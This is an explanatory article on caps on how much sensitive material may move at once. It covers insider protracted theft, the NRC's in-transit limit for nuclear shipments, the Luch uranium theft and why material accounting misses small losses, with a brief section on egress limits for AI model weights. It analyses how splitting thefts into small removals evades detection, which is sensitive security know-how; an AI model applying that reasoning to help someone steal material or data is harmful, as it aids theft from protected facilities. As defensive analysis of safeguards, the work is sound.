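# Limits on how much sensitive material or data may be moved at one time

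## How a limit on quantity slows a thief

A transfer limit is a cap on how much sensitive material or data may move in one transfer. Nuclear plant operators, suppliers of toxins and chemicals, and engineers who run protected computer networks use such caps. The caps are meant to force a thief who could otherwise take everything at once to make many trips, since each trip takes time and gives the guards another chance to notice. For example, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a 2020 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, says workers should take out of locked storage only the minimum that production needs at one time.

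"Transfer limit" is also the general name for a family of caps with four forms:

- A transfer limit in the narrow sense caps a single transfer. A cash machine pays out at most £300 per withdrawal.
- An in-transit limit caps the total in all transfers under way at the same moment. A jeweller posts the next parcel of rings only after the last one has arrived.
- A running-total limit caps the sum of transfers by or to one party over a stated period. A pharmacy sells each customer no more than two boxes of a cold remedy a month.
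- A rate limit caps how fast the flow can go. A narrow pipe fills a bath slowly, however far anyone opens the tap. For data leaving a protected computing environment, this is an outbound bandwidth limit, or egress limit.

These limits restrict different things. If a cash machine has only a cap per withdrawal, the customer can put the card straight back in, so neither the day's total nor the speed is limited. The jeweller's rule limits the loss from a single robbery of the post, but not how much leaves the shop over a year. The pharmacy's rule limits the month's total, but only if the staff recognise a returning customer. The pipe sets a minimum time for drawing any given amount of water, whoever draws it. In practice people combine these limits, and banks, for example, set a daily limit as well as a limit per withdrawal.

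The target quantity is the amount a thief needs for the haul to serve its purpose. Someone stealing bricks from a builder's yard to make a garden wall needs perhaps 2,000. For plutonium, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity" of 8 kg, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. Abrupt theft means taking the target quantity in one removal, such as by loading all the bricks onto a lorry one night. Protracted theft means taking it in many small removals, such as by carrying home four bricks every evening for 500 evenings. Splitting is the broader practice of dividing one large transfer into several that each stay under a limit. The thief can split a transfer across time, people, accounts or sites, for instance by sending accomplices to three different yards.

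An insider is a person whose authorised access, authority or knowledge could help with a theft, such as a yard foreman with a key. One of these can be enough. The IAEA's example is a headquarters manager who rarely visits the plant but could issue a counterfeit delivery order. Insiders matter more than burglars for quantity limits because someone like the foreman returns every day, while a burglar seldom gets in twice.

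### The arithmetic of repeated removals

Call the target quantity Q and the cap on each removal c. The thief then needs n = Q/c removals, rounded up. Suppose that guards catch any one removal with probability p, and that the outcome of one removal has no bearing on the next. The thief escapes a single removal with probability 1 − p, and escapes all of them with probability

(1 − p)^n

Suppose a thief needs Q = 5 kg and guards have a probability p = 0.05 of detecting each removal, a number chosen only for illustration. Without a cap, the thief needs one removal and escapes 95% of the time. With a cap of 100 g, the thief needs fifty removals, and the chance of escape drops to 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. The guards have about a 50% chance of catching the thief by the fourteenth removal, when the haul is at most 1.4 kg.

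People who assess real plants use a longer version. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Protracted Theft Analysis*, a set of training slides from a US government laboratory, has trainees compare three ways of taking 5 kg: five removals of 1,000 g, ten of 500 g or twenty of 250 g, at one a day. The slides separate three occasions for detection. Guards or colleagues may notice the thief picking material up (n times), stocktakers may notice that material is missing (i times), and the gate may catch the thief going out (m times). The chance of detection is then

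1 − (1 − Pda)^n × (1 − Pd(t))^i × (1 − Pde)^m

where Pda, Pd(t) and Pde are the chances of detection at one pick-up, one stocktaking and one exit.

The extra terms show that the cap's location matters. The IAEA asks evaluators to consider both a thief who leaves the site with each small quantity and one who hides the material inside and carries it all out at once. In the second case, a cap on withdrawals from the store raises n, the number of pick-ups, but leaves m, the number of exits, at 1. As an invented example, suppose the chance of detection is 2% per pick-up, 30% per stocktaking and 5% per exit, with twenty pick-ups and two stocktakings. A thief who leaves after each pick-up escapes detection about 12% of the time, compared with about 31% for one who leaves only once. A second cap at the gate, on how much may leave the site at one time, would remove most of that advantage.

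### When smaller removals are harder to see

The worked example assumes that guards are as likely to notice 100 g leaving as 5 kg, which is often untrue. A radiation detector, a weighing scale or a suspicious colleague is usually less likely to detect a smaller amount. If p instead shrinks in proportion to the amount taken, it falls from 5% at 100 g to 2.5% at 50 g. Halving the cap from 100 g to 50 g then doubles the removals to 100, and the thief's chance of escape is 0.975^100, or about 0.08, which is no lower than before.

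| Size of each removal | Removals needed for 5 kg | Chance of escape if p stays at 5% | Chance of escape if p shrinks with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 5 | 77% | 3.1% |
| 500 g | 10 | 60% | 5.6% |
| 250 g | 20 | 36% | 6.9% |
| 100 g | 50 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 50 g | 100 | 0.6% | 8.0% |

In the last column, the chance of escape rises slowly as the removals get smaller, approaching about 8.2%. (With p = kx for a removal of size x, the chance (1 − kx)^(Q/x) tends to e^(−kQ), and kQ is 2.5 here.) Under this assumption, a tighter cap gives the defender more time but does not make the thief more likely to be caught.

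A tighter cap can even help the thief. If p, the chance of detecting a single removal, falls to a quarter whenever the removal halves in size, a hundred removals of 50 g all escape detection about 28% of the time. Instruments also register nothing below a certain amount. The IAEA warns that insiders may take amounts under the measurement system's detection threshold, in which case p is zero for that instrument, however many times the thief repeats the removal.

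Ordinary fraud follows the same pattern. In *Entries Tagged "theft"*, the security writer Schneier (2025) discusses a man who got the delivery company DoorDash to pay repeatedly for the same undelivered orders, hundreds of times for many of them. Schneier guesses that the man would have got away with it if he had kept the numbers small, because investigations start only when the missing sum is "too big to ignore". A Carnegie Mellon University (2012) study of insider crime found that offenders who went "low and slow" did more damage and escaped detection for longer. The study presumably draws on cases that came to light, so it leaves out slow thieves whom nobody noticed.

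### Why independence flatters the defender

Raising 1 − p to the power n also relies on each removal having an independent chance of detection. This is doubtful for an insider, because whatever hid the first removal (a falsified record, a blind corner, a colleague who doesn't look up) is probably still there for the second.

Suppose half of all thieves work where nobody can see them, so that p = 0, while the other half face p = 10%. The average is still 5%, but after fifty removals nearly all of the second half have been caught and none of the first. Overall, just over 50% of thieves escape, compared with the 7.7% expected if every thief faced p = 5%. Whenever p differs from thief to thief, the true average chance of escape is at least as high as the formula gives for the average p. Insiders will also tend to end up in the group with the lower p because, as the IAEA points out, they can pick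 the weakest target and the best moment.

The point came up early in nuclear security. Sicherman's *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries* modelled the checks that follow a theft at a plant, such as daily inspections and monthly inventories. In one illustration, the custodian of the material is the only person who does the daily check, so the chance that it exposes the custodian is effectively zero every day. In another, the first check has a 50% chance of finding the loss and the second only 10%, because a cover-up that worked once is likelier to work again. If every later check also had a 10% chance, a thief would go undetected through sixty checks about one time in a thousand. Practitioners judged that "overly optimistic", so Sicherman let the chance keep falling, to 7% at the third check and 5% at the fourth. Carried out to sixty checks, his formula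 gives the thief about a 20% chance of going undetected.

Those inputs are illustrative, and the size of the gap depends on them. However, Sicherman allows that some cover-ups become more likely to fail with repetition, and the IAEA tells evaluators to account for the higher chance of detection when someone repeats the same act many times. Al-Ayat and Sicherman (1991), in *Evaluating Safeguards Effectiveness Against Protracted Theft of Special Nuclear Material by Insiders*, therefore asked of each safeguard whether its second and later uses work as well as its first. Where the insider takes part in the check, it seems safer to assume that they do not.

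### What has to stand behind a cap

A cap on quantity therefore does little by itself. The first requirement is that the chance of detecting each removal does not fall as removals get smaller. Defenders can achieve this by monitoring the act of removal as well as the amount. A badge reader on a vault door records a visit whether the visitor takes 5 g or 500 g. Rules that require two people to be present, or someone to authorise each movement in advance, also apply whatever the amount. The IAEA recommends all of these measures. They move the defender from the right-hand column of the table towards the one beside it, where a tighter cap is effective.

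Somebody also has to add up the removals, because each may be too small to justify an alarm even when the total is serious. The IAEA describes an insider who repeatedly takes small, low-risk amounts of nuclear material from a less protected area until the total would call for much stricter protection. The count has to combine removals by different people and from different places, as well as over time, or thieves can avoid detection by splitting them up. Plants have missed such thefts. Leonid Smirnov took nearly 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium from his workplace over several months and, according to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, the facility noticed nothing until police found some on him in an unrelated encounter. Statistical methods for telling a slow loss from ordinary measurement error also have limits.

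The response must also come before the thief reaches Q. The IAEA states this as a requirement for protracted theft, and a tighter cap helps by allowing more time to respond. Suppose a plant takes stock every thirty days and the thief makes one removal a day. At 1 kg a day, the theft takes five days, and about five times in six it fits entirely between two stocktakings. At 100 g a day, it takes fifty days, so at least one stocktaking must occur before the thief has the full 5 kg. The stocktakers may still miss the loss, or staff may be slow to act on it. Sicherman counts a loss as detected only once staff have worked out what set off the alarm, which could be a clerical error, a falsified record or a real theft. If that takes three weeks, the thief can keep removing material during that time.

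### Model weights

People have recently applied the same reasoning to protecting AI models. A model of the kind behind a chatbot consists largely of model weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model performs well. RAND, a US research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. California's law on frontier AI, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, similarly defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training". Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model without paying to train it. A quantity limit is worth considering because the weights take up so much space. A password or a short formula fits on a single line, so any limit loose enough to let people work would let the whole secret out in one transfer. A model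 with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, so a limit on outgoing data can make copying it take a long time.

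## Nuclear shipments and the limit on material in transit

Nuclear material in transit lacks the vaults, gates and staff that protect it inside a plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear companies, therefore lets a company ship small loads of weapons-usable material under light protection only while all such loads in transit total less than a fixed threshold. Beyond that, the company must hold some loads back or guard them as heavily as a single large shipment.

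### How regulators set the thresholds

The main materials that can power a nuclear explosive are plutonium and two forms of uranium, U-235 and U-233. Natural uranium is less than 1% U-235. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium is considered highly enriched at 20% or more. Regulators sort these materials into three categories by type and weight, with the strictest protection for Category I. The thresholds below apply to material that has not been through a reactor. NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* (1978) takes them from an IAEA circular, INFCIRC/225.

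| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| U-233 | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| U-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| U-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
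| U-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The uranium weights refer to the U-235 alone. A 10 kg block of uranium enriched to 20% contains 2 kg of U-235, so it falls in Category II. Spent reactor fuel can drop one category while it gives off more than 1 gray of radiation an hour at one metre, a dose rate that would make it very dangerous to carry away.

How much protection a load gets depends on its category. For international journeys, NRC's *Appendix E to Part 73* copies the levels from the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty. For Category II and III loads, the sender, receiver and carrier must agree beforehand when, where and how responsibility will pass between them. Category I loads must also have escorts who watch them constantly and stay in close contact with response forces.

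For Category I, American rules replace the separate thresholds with a single sum. It goes back at least to November 1973, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, tightened its requirements. According to *AEC Experience Applying Strengthened Physical Protection Requirements*, the new rules applied to any company with 5,000 g or more by the formula

grams = grams of U-235 + 2.5 × (grams of U-233 + grams of plutonium)

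where the U-235 counts only if the uranium is enriched to 20% or more. An amount that reaches 5,000 g is a formula quantity, and the NRC treats the term as a synonym for Category I. The two systems agree for a single material, since 2 kg of plutonium multiplied by 2.5 gives 5,000 g. The formula adds something when a company holds a mixture. A kilogram of plutonium and 2.5 kg of U-235 would each fall in Category II on their own line of the table, but together they make exactly one formula quantity.

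The IAEA's significant quantity is four times the formula quantity for plutonium (8 kg) and five times for highly enriched uranium (25 kg of U-235). IAEA inspectors use the significant quantity to plan their checks on whether a government has diverted material from peaceful use, while a company uses the formula quantity to work out when it needs armed guards. It makes sense for guarding to start at the lower amount, because thieves might combine material from several thefts.

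However, NRC staff reasoned as if the formula quantity were roughly what a thief would need to make a nuclear explosive. *Physical Protection of Category II and III Material in Transit* (Dircks, 1979), a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, described Category II loads as too small to make one. The formula quantity served as the target quantity, Q, from the previous section.

Any quantity threshold makes protection requirements drop abruptly just below it. Before 1979, the NRC had no specific protection requirements for amounts under 5 formula kilograms (kilograms as calculated by the NRC's formula). Minogue and Dircks (1979) pointed out in a staff paper, *Physical Protection of Category II and III Material*, that 4.9 formula kilograms are almost as important as 5.0.

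### The rule, clause by clause

Section 73.24 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Prohibitions* (eCFR, 1979), contains the in-transit limit. The section has two clauses, and the NRC can approve exceptions to either.

Clause (a), which covers passenger aircraft, is a transfer limit in the narrow sense. No shipment may contain more than 350 g of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. For plutonium or U-233, the maximum is 20 g or 20 curies, whichever is less. The curie is a unit of radioactivity, and the curie limit is the lower one for the more radioactive forms of plutonium. Twenty curies of plutonium-238, for example, weigh only a little over a gram. Thieves who stole only from passenger flights would need at least 15 shipments of uranium, or 100 of plutonium, to collect a formula quantity.

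Clause (b) is the in-transit limit. It applies to a licensee, meaning a company with an NRC licence, that sends shipments each smaller than a formula quantity. If the shipments under way at the same time could together equal or exceed a formula quantity, the licensee has two ways to comply:

- It can schedule the shipments so that the total in transit always stays below a formula quantity. It must then confirm and log each arrival at the final destination, and keep the log for three years after the last entry.
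- It can give some of the shipments the protection that a formula quantity would get, so that the rest, which travel without it, total less than a formula quantity.

Suppose a licensee has three loads, each containing 2 kg of U-235. Two can leave on Monday because they total 4 kg. The third would bring the total to 6 kg, so it must wait until the licensee confirms that one of the others has arrived. If the customer cannot wait, the licensee can send the third load on Monday under full guard, since only 4 kg would then travel with light protection. If each load contained 2.5 kg, two would total exactly 5 kg, so the second would also have to wait.

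Guard requirements rise sharply when a shipment contains a formula quantity. The text that NRC staff sent to the commissioners in March 1979, which Felton (1982) released in answer to a freedom of information request, required seven armed escorts for a domestic road or rail shipment of that size, down from nine in an earlier draft. The staff wanted enough guards to engage a small group of attackers and delay the theft. They wanted the guards in two separate groups so that no single act could stop both from calling the control centre.

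Because the licensee must confirm arrivals, the limit also protects against a thief who steals one load after another. Suppose one of Monday's two loads disappears and the other arrives. The licensee may send a third, since it and the missing load total 4 kg. If the third also disappears, the licensee cannot send a fourth 2 kg load, because that would bring the total to 6 kg, so the thief is left with 4 kg, short of the target. This reading assumes that a missing load still counts as being in transit, which clause (b) does not state explicitly, and that the log is right. A licensee that relied on expected arrival times without confirming them would keep sending loads to the thief.

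When nuclear material is stolen in transit, the defender can detect the theft because the material is missing at the destination. Under a similar in-transit limit for model weights, the defender would not have that signal if a thief copied the file and let the original arrive on time.

### Why the NRC wrote it

The NRC published the limit on 28 November 1979, at page 68188 of volume 44 of the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. The limit was a small part of the Physical Protection Upgrade Rule, which mostly concerned formula quantities. The commission had published drafts in July 1977 and August 1978, and commenters questioned the threat and the cost.

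At the same time, the NRC was writing lighter rules for Categories II and III, partly to show US support for the IAEA's recommendations. When commenters asked for the technical justification, Minogue and Dircks replied that repeated thefts of smaller amounts could add up to more than a formula quantity. Since no single theft would yield that much, the staff thought it sufficient to detect each one, which is much cheaper than preventing it. Shippers of Category II material therefore had to use containers with tamper-indicating seals, arrange to hear at once when a load arrived or failed to arrive, and immediately trace any that went missing.

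This approach depends on someone responding to one theft before the next occurs. Thieves who took two 3 kg loads on the same afternoon would have their formula quantity before anyone knew that the first load was missing. Dircks said the threat of multiple thefts was "the prime consideration" when the commissioners decided to prohibit such overlapping shipments. The limit leaves time to detect a theft and respond, and without it the lighter rules for individual loads would be hard to defend.

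The prohibition covers only shipments by the same licensee. Two companies could each ship 4 kg by road on the same day without breaking the rule. In October 1979 Dircks proposed to close this gap by letting the NRC order one or more shippers to delay whenever their Category II loads might together reach a formula quantity. If a load went missing, the NRC could hold the others until it was found or accounted for.

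He compared this with copying the rules of the Department of Energy, which handled the government's own material. Those rules required a truck carrying nothing else, locked cargo compartments, a search of the vehicle before loading and at least two escorts. When NRC staff asked for the technical basis, the department seems to have had no formal assessment. It had chosen requirements it thought its contractors could reasonably manage.

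Dircks priced the main options for moving a 500-pound load 800 miles. Ordinary truck freight cost about $85, while a dedicated truck from a specialised haulier, with one escort besides the driver, cost about $1,431. The uranium was worth between $40,000 and $280,000, so the dedicated truck would have added at most about 3.5% to the delivered price. He still recommended only the power to delay shipments, partly because none of the extra measures would have stopped an armed gang. He saw little or no technical case for them once a formula quantity could never be in transit at one time.

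That "never" is too strong, because although the power to delay would keep the total on the road below 5 formula kilograms, thieves could still add a stolen load to material they already had. The NRC would also need to know about every relevant shipment in advance, and it already gets much of that information under current rules. The NRC's *Requirement for advance notice of shipment* requires a licensee planning to ship a formula quantity or a Category II load to give written notice at least ten days ahead, with the quantity, route and expected times. The licensee must also telephone two days before departure, two hours before departure, on arrival, and whenever the schedule changes by more than six hours.

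### A few large loads or many small ones

The in-transit limit leaves the licensee a choice. It can put everything into one heavily guarded convoy, or send many lightly guarded loads a few at a time. Consider a company that has to move 12 kg of U-235, and thieves who need 5 kg. Let p be the chance that they steal any one load. If all 12 kg goes in a single convoy with p = 0.01, the thieves have a 1% chance of success. If the company sends three loads of 4 kg, they must steal at least two. Provided that the loads are independent, the chance of that is

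3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p still at 0.01, this comes to about 0.0003, less than a thirtieth of the convoy's risk. The table shows the same calculation for other ways of dividing the 12 kg. The last column gives the risk per load at which each plan becomes as dangerous as the single convoy.

| Loads | Thefts needed for 5 kg | Chance of success if p is 1% | Risk per load that matches the convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
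| One of 12 kg | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Two of 6 kg | 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Three of 4 kg | 2 | 0.03% | 5.9% |
| Four of 3 kg | 2 | 0.06% | 4.2% |
| Six of 2 kg | 3 | 0.002% | 8.5% |

Dividing the material helps only when it raises the number of thefts the thieves need, which happens when the loads fall below certain sizes (5 kg, then 2.5 kg in this case). Two loads of 6 kg are worse than one of 12 kg, because either is enough for the thieves and they have two chances. Four loads of 3 kg are worse than three of 4 kg, because the thieves still need two and have more to choose from.

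If thieves have a 1% chance of stealing each load, the average loss is 0.12 kg in every row, however the company divides the material. Smaller loads make it less likely that thieves get enough for a weapon but more likely that they get some material.

#### What lighter protection does to the risk

The calculations so far use a p of 1% for every plan, which is fair only if each small load is guarded as well as the convoy. Some operators do provide that level of protection. *Nuclear Transport Security*, a 2020 guide from the World Nuclear Transport Institute and the World Institute for Nuclear Security, describes a series of flights that took nuclear material from Dounreay in Scotland to the United States between 2016 and 2019, all on military aircraft. But small loads are attractive largely because they need less protection. With three loads of 4 kg, the advantage over the convoy disappears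 once lighter protection raises p to about 6%. At that point the thieves also have a 17% chance of getting at least one load, and the average loss is about 0.7 kg, six times the convoy's.

A sixfold rise is plausible given how Category II loads travelled by road in 1979. According to Dircks, they went mainly as general freight. The carrier stopped to load and unload other people's goods, and might leave the material at a depot until another truck collected it. Dircks considered the material most vulnerable at these stops. The load had no escort, whereas the convoy had seven armed guards. The operators that the WNTI guide describes now commonly move Category I and II material by road in high-security vehicles with escorts.

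Theft statistics do little to narrow the range for p. When the IAEA released *Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material in Transport* (2024), the agency's Heather Looney said that transport-related incidents made up more than half of all thefts reported to its database since 1995. That share is a reason to worry about transport, but it doesn't give the rate of theft per journey. The database also covers radioactive material of every kind, and Looney gave no breakdown. The WNTI guide estimates that over 20 million packages of radioactive material travel each year, most of them small amounts for medicine, industry or research. Most of the thefts probably involved packages like these, which would make them a poor guide to the risk to a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

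#### When one group attacks several loads

It is doubtful that thefts of separate loads are independent, just as it was for an insider's repeated removals, because a group that has stolen one load probably has the means to steal another. With three 4 kg loads and p at 1%, the chance that thieves get at least one is about 3%. If stealing one load gives them a one-in-three chance of stealing a second, their overall chance of reaching 5 kg is back to about 1%, the same as for the convoy. A dispatcher who leaks the whole timetable could easily raise the chance of a second theft to one in three.

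The in-transit limit counters this. Any two of the 4 kg loads would make 8 kg, so the company may not send them together under light protection. It has to send them one at a time, or put two of the three under full guard. If it sends them one at a time and confirms each arrival, it will know about the first theft before the second load leaves, and can stop shipping. The thieves' chance of a second success then depends mainly on whether the log is accurate and how soon shipments resume. The limit protects the material more by giving the company time to react than by making thieves succeed at several unlikely thefts. That time matters because the need for several thefts and the light protection would do little to stop a well-armed group with good information.

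Another weakness is that the calculation assumes the thieves still need 5 kg. If they already have 1 kg from elsewhere, a single 4 kg load is enough. Their chance of getting one is about 3%, three times the risk with the convoy. The case for small loads is therefore strongest when the loads are well below the target quantity and plants would notice small amounts missing from their stores.

#### Time on the road and handovers

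Splitting material into small loads means more journeys, while transport rules are meant to keep exposure short. The US requirements for Category II material, which the NRC wrote to match the IAEA's recommendations, oblige the shipper to minimise time in transit by "reducing the number and duration of nuclear material transfers" and by choosing a safe and direct route. A "transfer" is a handover during the journey, such as from a truck to an aircraft. Three loads that each change vehicles twice involve six handovers, while a single convoy would involve two. A company that divides its material can offset some of the added exposure by sending each load straight through, but then it needs a dedicated vehicle and loses most of the saving.

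Extra journeys also require more planning and create more information to protect. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Series No. 26-G*, its 2015 guide to moving nuclear material, calls for a security plan for Category I and II loads that covers the route, stops, handover at the destination and who may take delivery. It also recommends that national authorities decide which transport information is sensitive and keep it confidential. When small loads move regularly, more people have a reason to know the timetable, and outsiders have more chances to work it out.

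The case for dividing material still holds, but these points suggest an order of preference. A company might first ask whether the material needs to move at all, then use the fewest loads that keep each one well below the target quantity, and only then consider ordinary freight. Packages in one vehicle should count as a single load because a hijacker would get all of them, so 6 kg split among three boxes in the same trailer is still a 6 kg load.

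#### Relying on distance between sites

The NRC has also relied on separation for material that is not being moved. In 1978, many universities objected that they could not afford the protection proposed for their sealed plutonium-beryllium neutron sources, which generally contained between 16 and 161 g of plutonium each. Minogue and Dircks agreed to exempt the sources because anyone who wanted 2 kg of plutonium would have to steal from many widely separated sites without being caught. The exemption cut the number of licensees under the Category III rules from about 500 to 61.

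The staff kept a limit of 500 g of plutonium in such sources, reasoning that a larger accumulation would undermine the argument. The exemption is still in the eCFR, and the limit applies to the total at any one site or group of adjoining sites. To collect 2 kg, thieves would need at least 13 sources of 161 g each, or 125 of 16 g. If every site held the full 500 g, though, they would need to rob only four sites. The protection therefore depends on how much plutonium typical sites hold and on someone noticing after the first theft or two.

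Buildings on a single site are a harder case. Under the same eCFR rules, a licensee with a Category II amount spread over several buildings may treat a building that holds no more than a Category III amount separately. This saves the licensee some money, and an outsider would still have to break into more than one building. The separation gives less protection against an insider who works in all the buildings and can take a little from each, which is less obvious than a missing truck.

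## Finding small losses inside a nuclear plant

People notice a missing truck within hours, but they may never notice a few grams missing from a workshop. Leonid Smirnov's employer never noticed that he was taking uranium home. Plants guard against such thefts by controlling the people who handle the material and by measuring the material to check that none is missing. In a large plant, measurement is poor at detecting small thefts.

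### The theft at Luch

Smirnov was a chemical engineer who had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, south of Moscow. His job was to weigh highly enriched uranium, account for it and dispense it to research teams. Between May and September 1992 he took small amounts home, in 25 to 30 removals by CSIS's count. Smirnov said in Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 television interview whose title gets his first name wrong, that investigators put the total at 1,538 g. Inflation had eaten up his salary, and although he had no buyer, he hoped to make about $500 for a refrigerator, a stove and repairs to his flat.

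The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material* dates the seizure to 9 October 1992, at Podolsk railway station. Smirnov told Frontline that the police had come for neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries, whom he had stopped to greet. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* says the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment. In both accounts, nobody was looking for uranium. Smirnov received three years' probation. Potter and Sokova (2002) count the theft as the first trafficking case in the former Soviet Union that mattered for the spread of nuclear weapons.

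The plant's accounting allowed for enough loss to hide the theft. Any process that handles powder or liquid loses a little in pipes, filters and waste, so plants set an allowance for "irretrievable" losses. Luch set its allowance at about 3%, which CSIS calls unusually high. Smirnov said he could take around 1% a month within it, while CSIS describes the whole 1.5 kg as 1% of the plant's material. Either way, the allowance for those months would have been about three times what he took, or 4.6 kg. Genuine losses must have used up some of that, but evidently not all of it.

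An allowance fixed as a percentage also grows with the amount of material a plant handles. At a plant handling 8,000 kg a year, 3% would be 240 kg. CSIS recommends basing the limit on the amount that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, which may be much less than a process normally loses. A plant can get closer to such a limit by measuring its waste and cleaning out its equipment, so it no longer has to assume where the missing material went.

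The uranium Smirnov stole contained about 1.4 kg of U-235, enough for Category II but well short of a formula quantity. At his pace, he would have needed between a year and eighteen months to reach a formula quantity. He stopped because he had passed 1,200 g, the amount in a newspaper story about another theft, and because his nerves were failing, not because of the plant's controls.

### Controlling withdrawals and watching the people

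A cap on withdrawals would probably not have stopped Smirnov, since his job gave him repeated access to small amounts. The IAEA's non-binding guide on insiders therefore recommends other controls in addition to keeping withdrawals to a minimum. The plant should keep control of material as it passes between process steps, and add barriers and surveillance when the material cannot go back into secure storage overnight.

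To authorise movements in advance, the plant needs a written procedure that specifies who may take material from a vault, when, and how staff approve and record the removal. A daily or weekly schedule also helps, because it makes an unscheduled visit stand out. Smirnov both handled the material and kept the records, but these rules work best when different people do those two jobs.

He also worked with the uranium alone. The IAEA recommends constant surveillance whenever anyone is inside the most sensitive areas, for instance by requiring two people to be present. Each must be able to see the other and the material clearly, and know enough about the work to recognise an incorrect procedure. Managers should rotate the pairs, since old friends tend to stop checking each other. Without such rules, colleagues are an unreliable safeguard. Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat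 Mitigation*, compared seven cases at nuclear and radiological sites and found that none of the sites had a strong habit of reporting suspicious behaviour. In most cases, the insider used access that came with the job.

Together, these controls must expose a protracted theft before the thief has collected the target quantity, whether at home or hidden on the site. If the thief hides the material on the site and takes it all out in one trip, the guards at the gate have only one chance to catch the thief, but until then a search or an emergency stocktaking can recover the material. The guide also calls for guards to keep searching people during evacuations and drills, when many people leave at once.

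For protracted theft, the IAEA recommends starting with the same evaluation as for abrupt theft, then adding the difficulties of stealing over time. The thief has to get through regular stocktakings, keep the records consistent, hide a growing amount of stolen material and pass the radiation monitors repeatedly. The IAEA guide gives no formula for combining these difficulties and sets no target for the chance of detection. Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, argues for building a quantitative and timely test for protracted theft into the accounting system itself. How well that could work depends on the size of the measurement errors.

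### How large a loss the accounts can reveal

At intervals, often once a year, a plant stops, measures everything it holds and compares the result with its books. The inventory difference, also called material unaccounted for, is

ID = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

where shipments include measured waste. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and finds 104.6 kg at the end. The inventory difference is 0.4 kg. Theft could explain it, but so could powder stuck in the equipment or an error in any of the four measurements.

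Call the standard deviation of the inventory difference s. It describes how far the figure typically strays from zero when nothing is missing. If the four measurements have independent errors with standard deviations s₁ to s₄, then

s = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)

The plant must choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, an honest plant's inventory difference exceeds 1.645s only 5% of the time, so a threshold of 1.645s gives a 5% false-alarm rate. Now suppose that a thief has taken an amount L. The bell curve keeps its width but moves up, so that its centre is at L. To raise the alarm 95% of the time, the plant needs 95% of the curve to lie above the threshold, which means that its centre must be another 1.645s higher. Hence

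L = 1.645s + 1.645s = 3.29s

A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an uncertainty of 1% has a standard deviation (s) of 80 kg. The smallest loss it can detect 95% of the time is 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg, which is 33 times the IAEA's significant quantity.

| Plutonium missing over the year | Chance that the yearly accounts raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 40 kg | 13% |
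| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

An 8 kg theft raises the chance of an alarm by about one percentage point. To detect it 95% of the time, the plant would have to measure its yearly flow to within 0.03%.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation in 1990 for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which was designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, reports that Miller got 246 kg, also with a 1% uncertainty and one stocktaking a year. This is slightly below 263 kg, which implies that Miller assumed a yearly flow of about 7,500 kg. Lyman says a diversion must exceed 246 kg before inspectors can be 95% certain of it. More exactly, a measured shortfall of half that size raises the alarm, and an actual loss of 246 kg would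 raise it 95% of the time.

The 1% figure was the IAEA's standard expectation for plants of this kind, and Lyman found it still in use in 2001. It is a planning value, so a good modern plant may do better. But even at 0.5%, the smallest detectable loss would be 132 kg, or more than 16 significant quantities.

Lyman suggests that, since the attacks of September 2001, people should tolerate more false alarms in return for better detection. Accepting a false alarm in one year out of five would bring a modest gain, lowering the threshold to 0.84s and the detectable loss to about 199 kg.

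The method detects losses much better in a small plant. If Smirnov was right that he took 1% a month, his laboratory handled roughly 44 kg a month. With 1% uncertainty, s would be 0.44 kg, about as much as he took each month. Monthly accounting would then have had a 26% chance of raising an alarm each month, and a better than even chance over the whole theft. These odds assume that the measurements were independent of the thief, but at Luch Smirnov did the weighing himself.

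### What happens when the numbers do not add up

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month. But an alarm only starts an investigation, and Lyman's examples show that investigations can take a long time. He worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of plutonium fuel, and chose cases that went badly, but the amounts of plutonium involved were large.

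At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment from the start of operations in 1988. By 1994 the inventory difference had grown to about 69 kg. The operator believed that the missing plutonium was still inside the equipment and had built an instrument to measure it in place, but the measurements were uncertain by about 15%, or about 10 kg. Presumably nobody had stolen any, but for years the IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity had been removed. It wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public. Cleaning and replacing the equipment cost $100 million and took until November 1996, when the operator said that the difference was below 10 kg.

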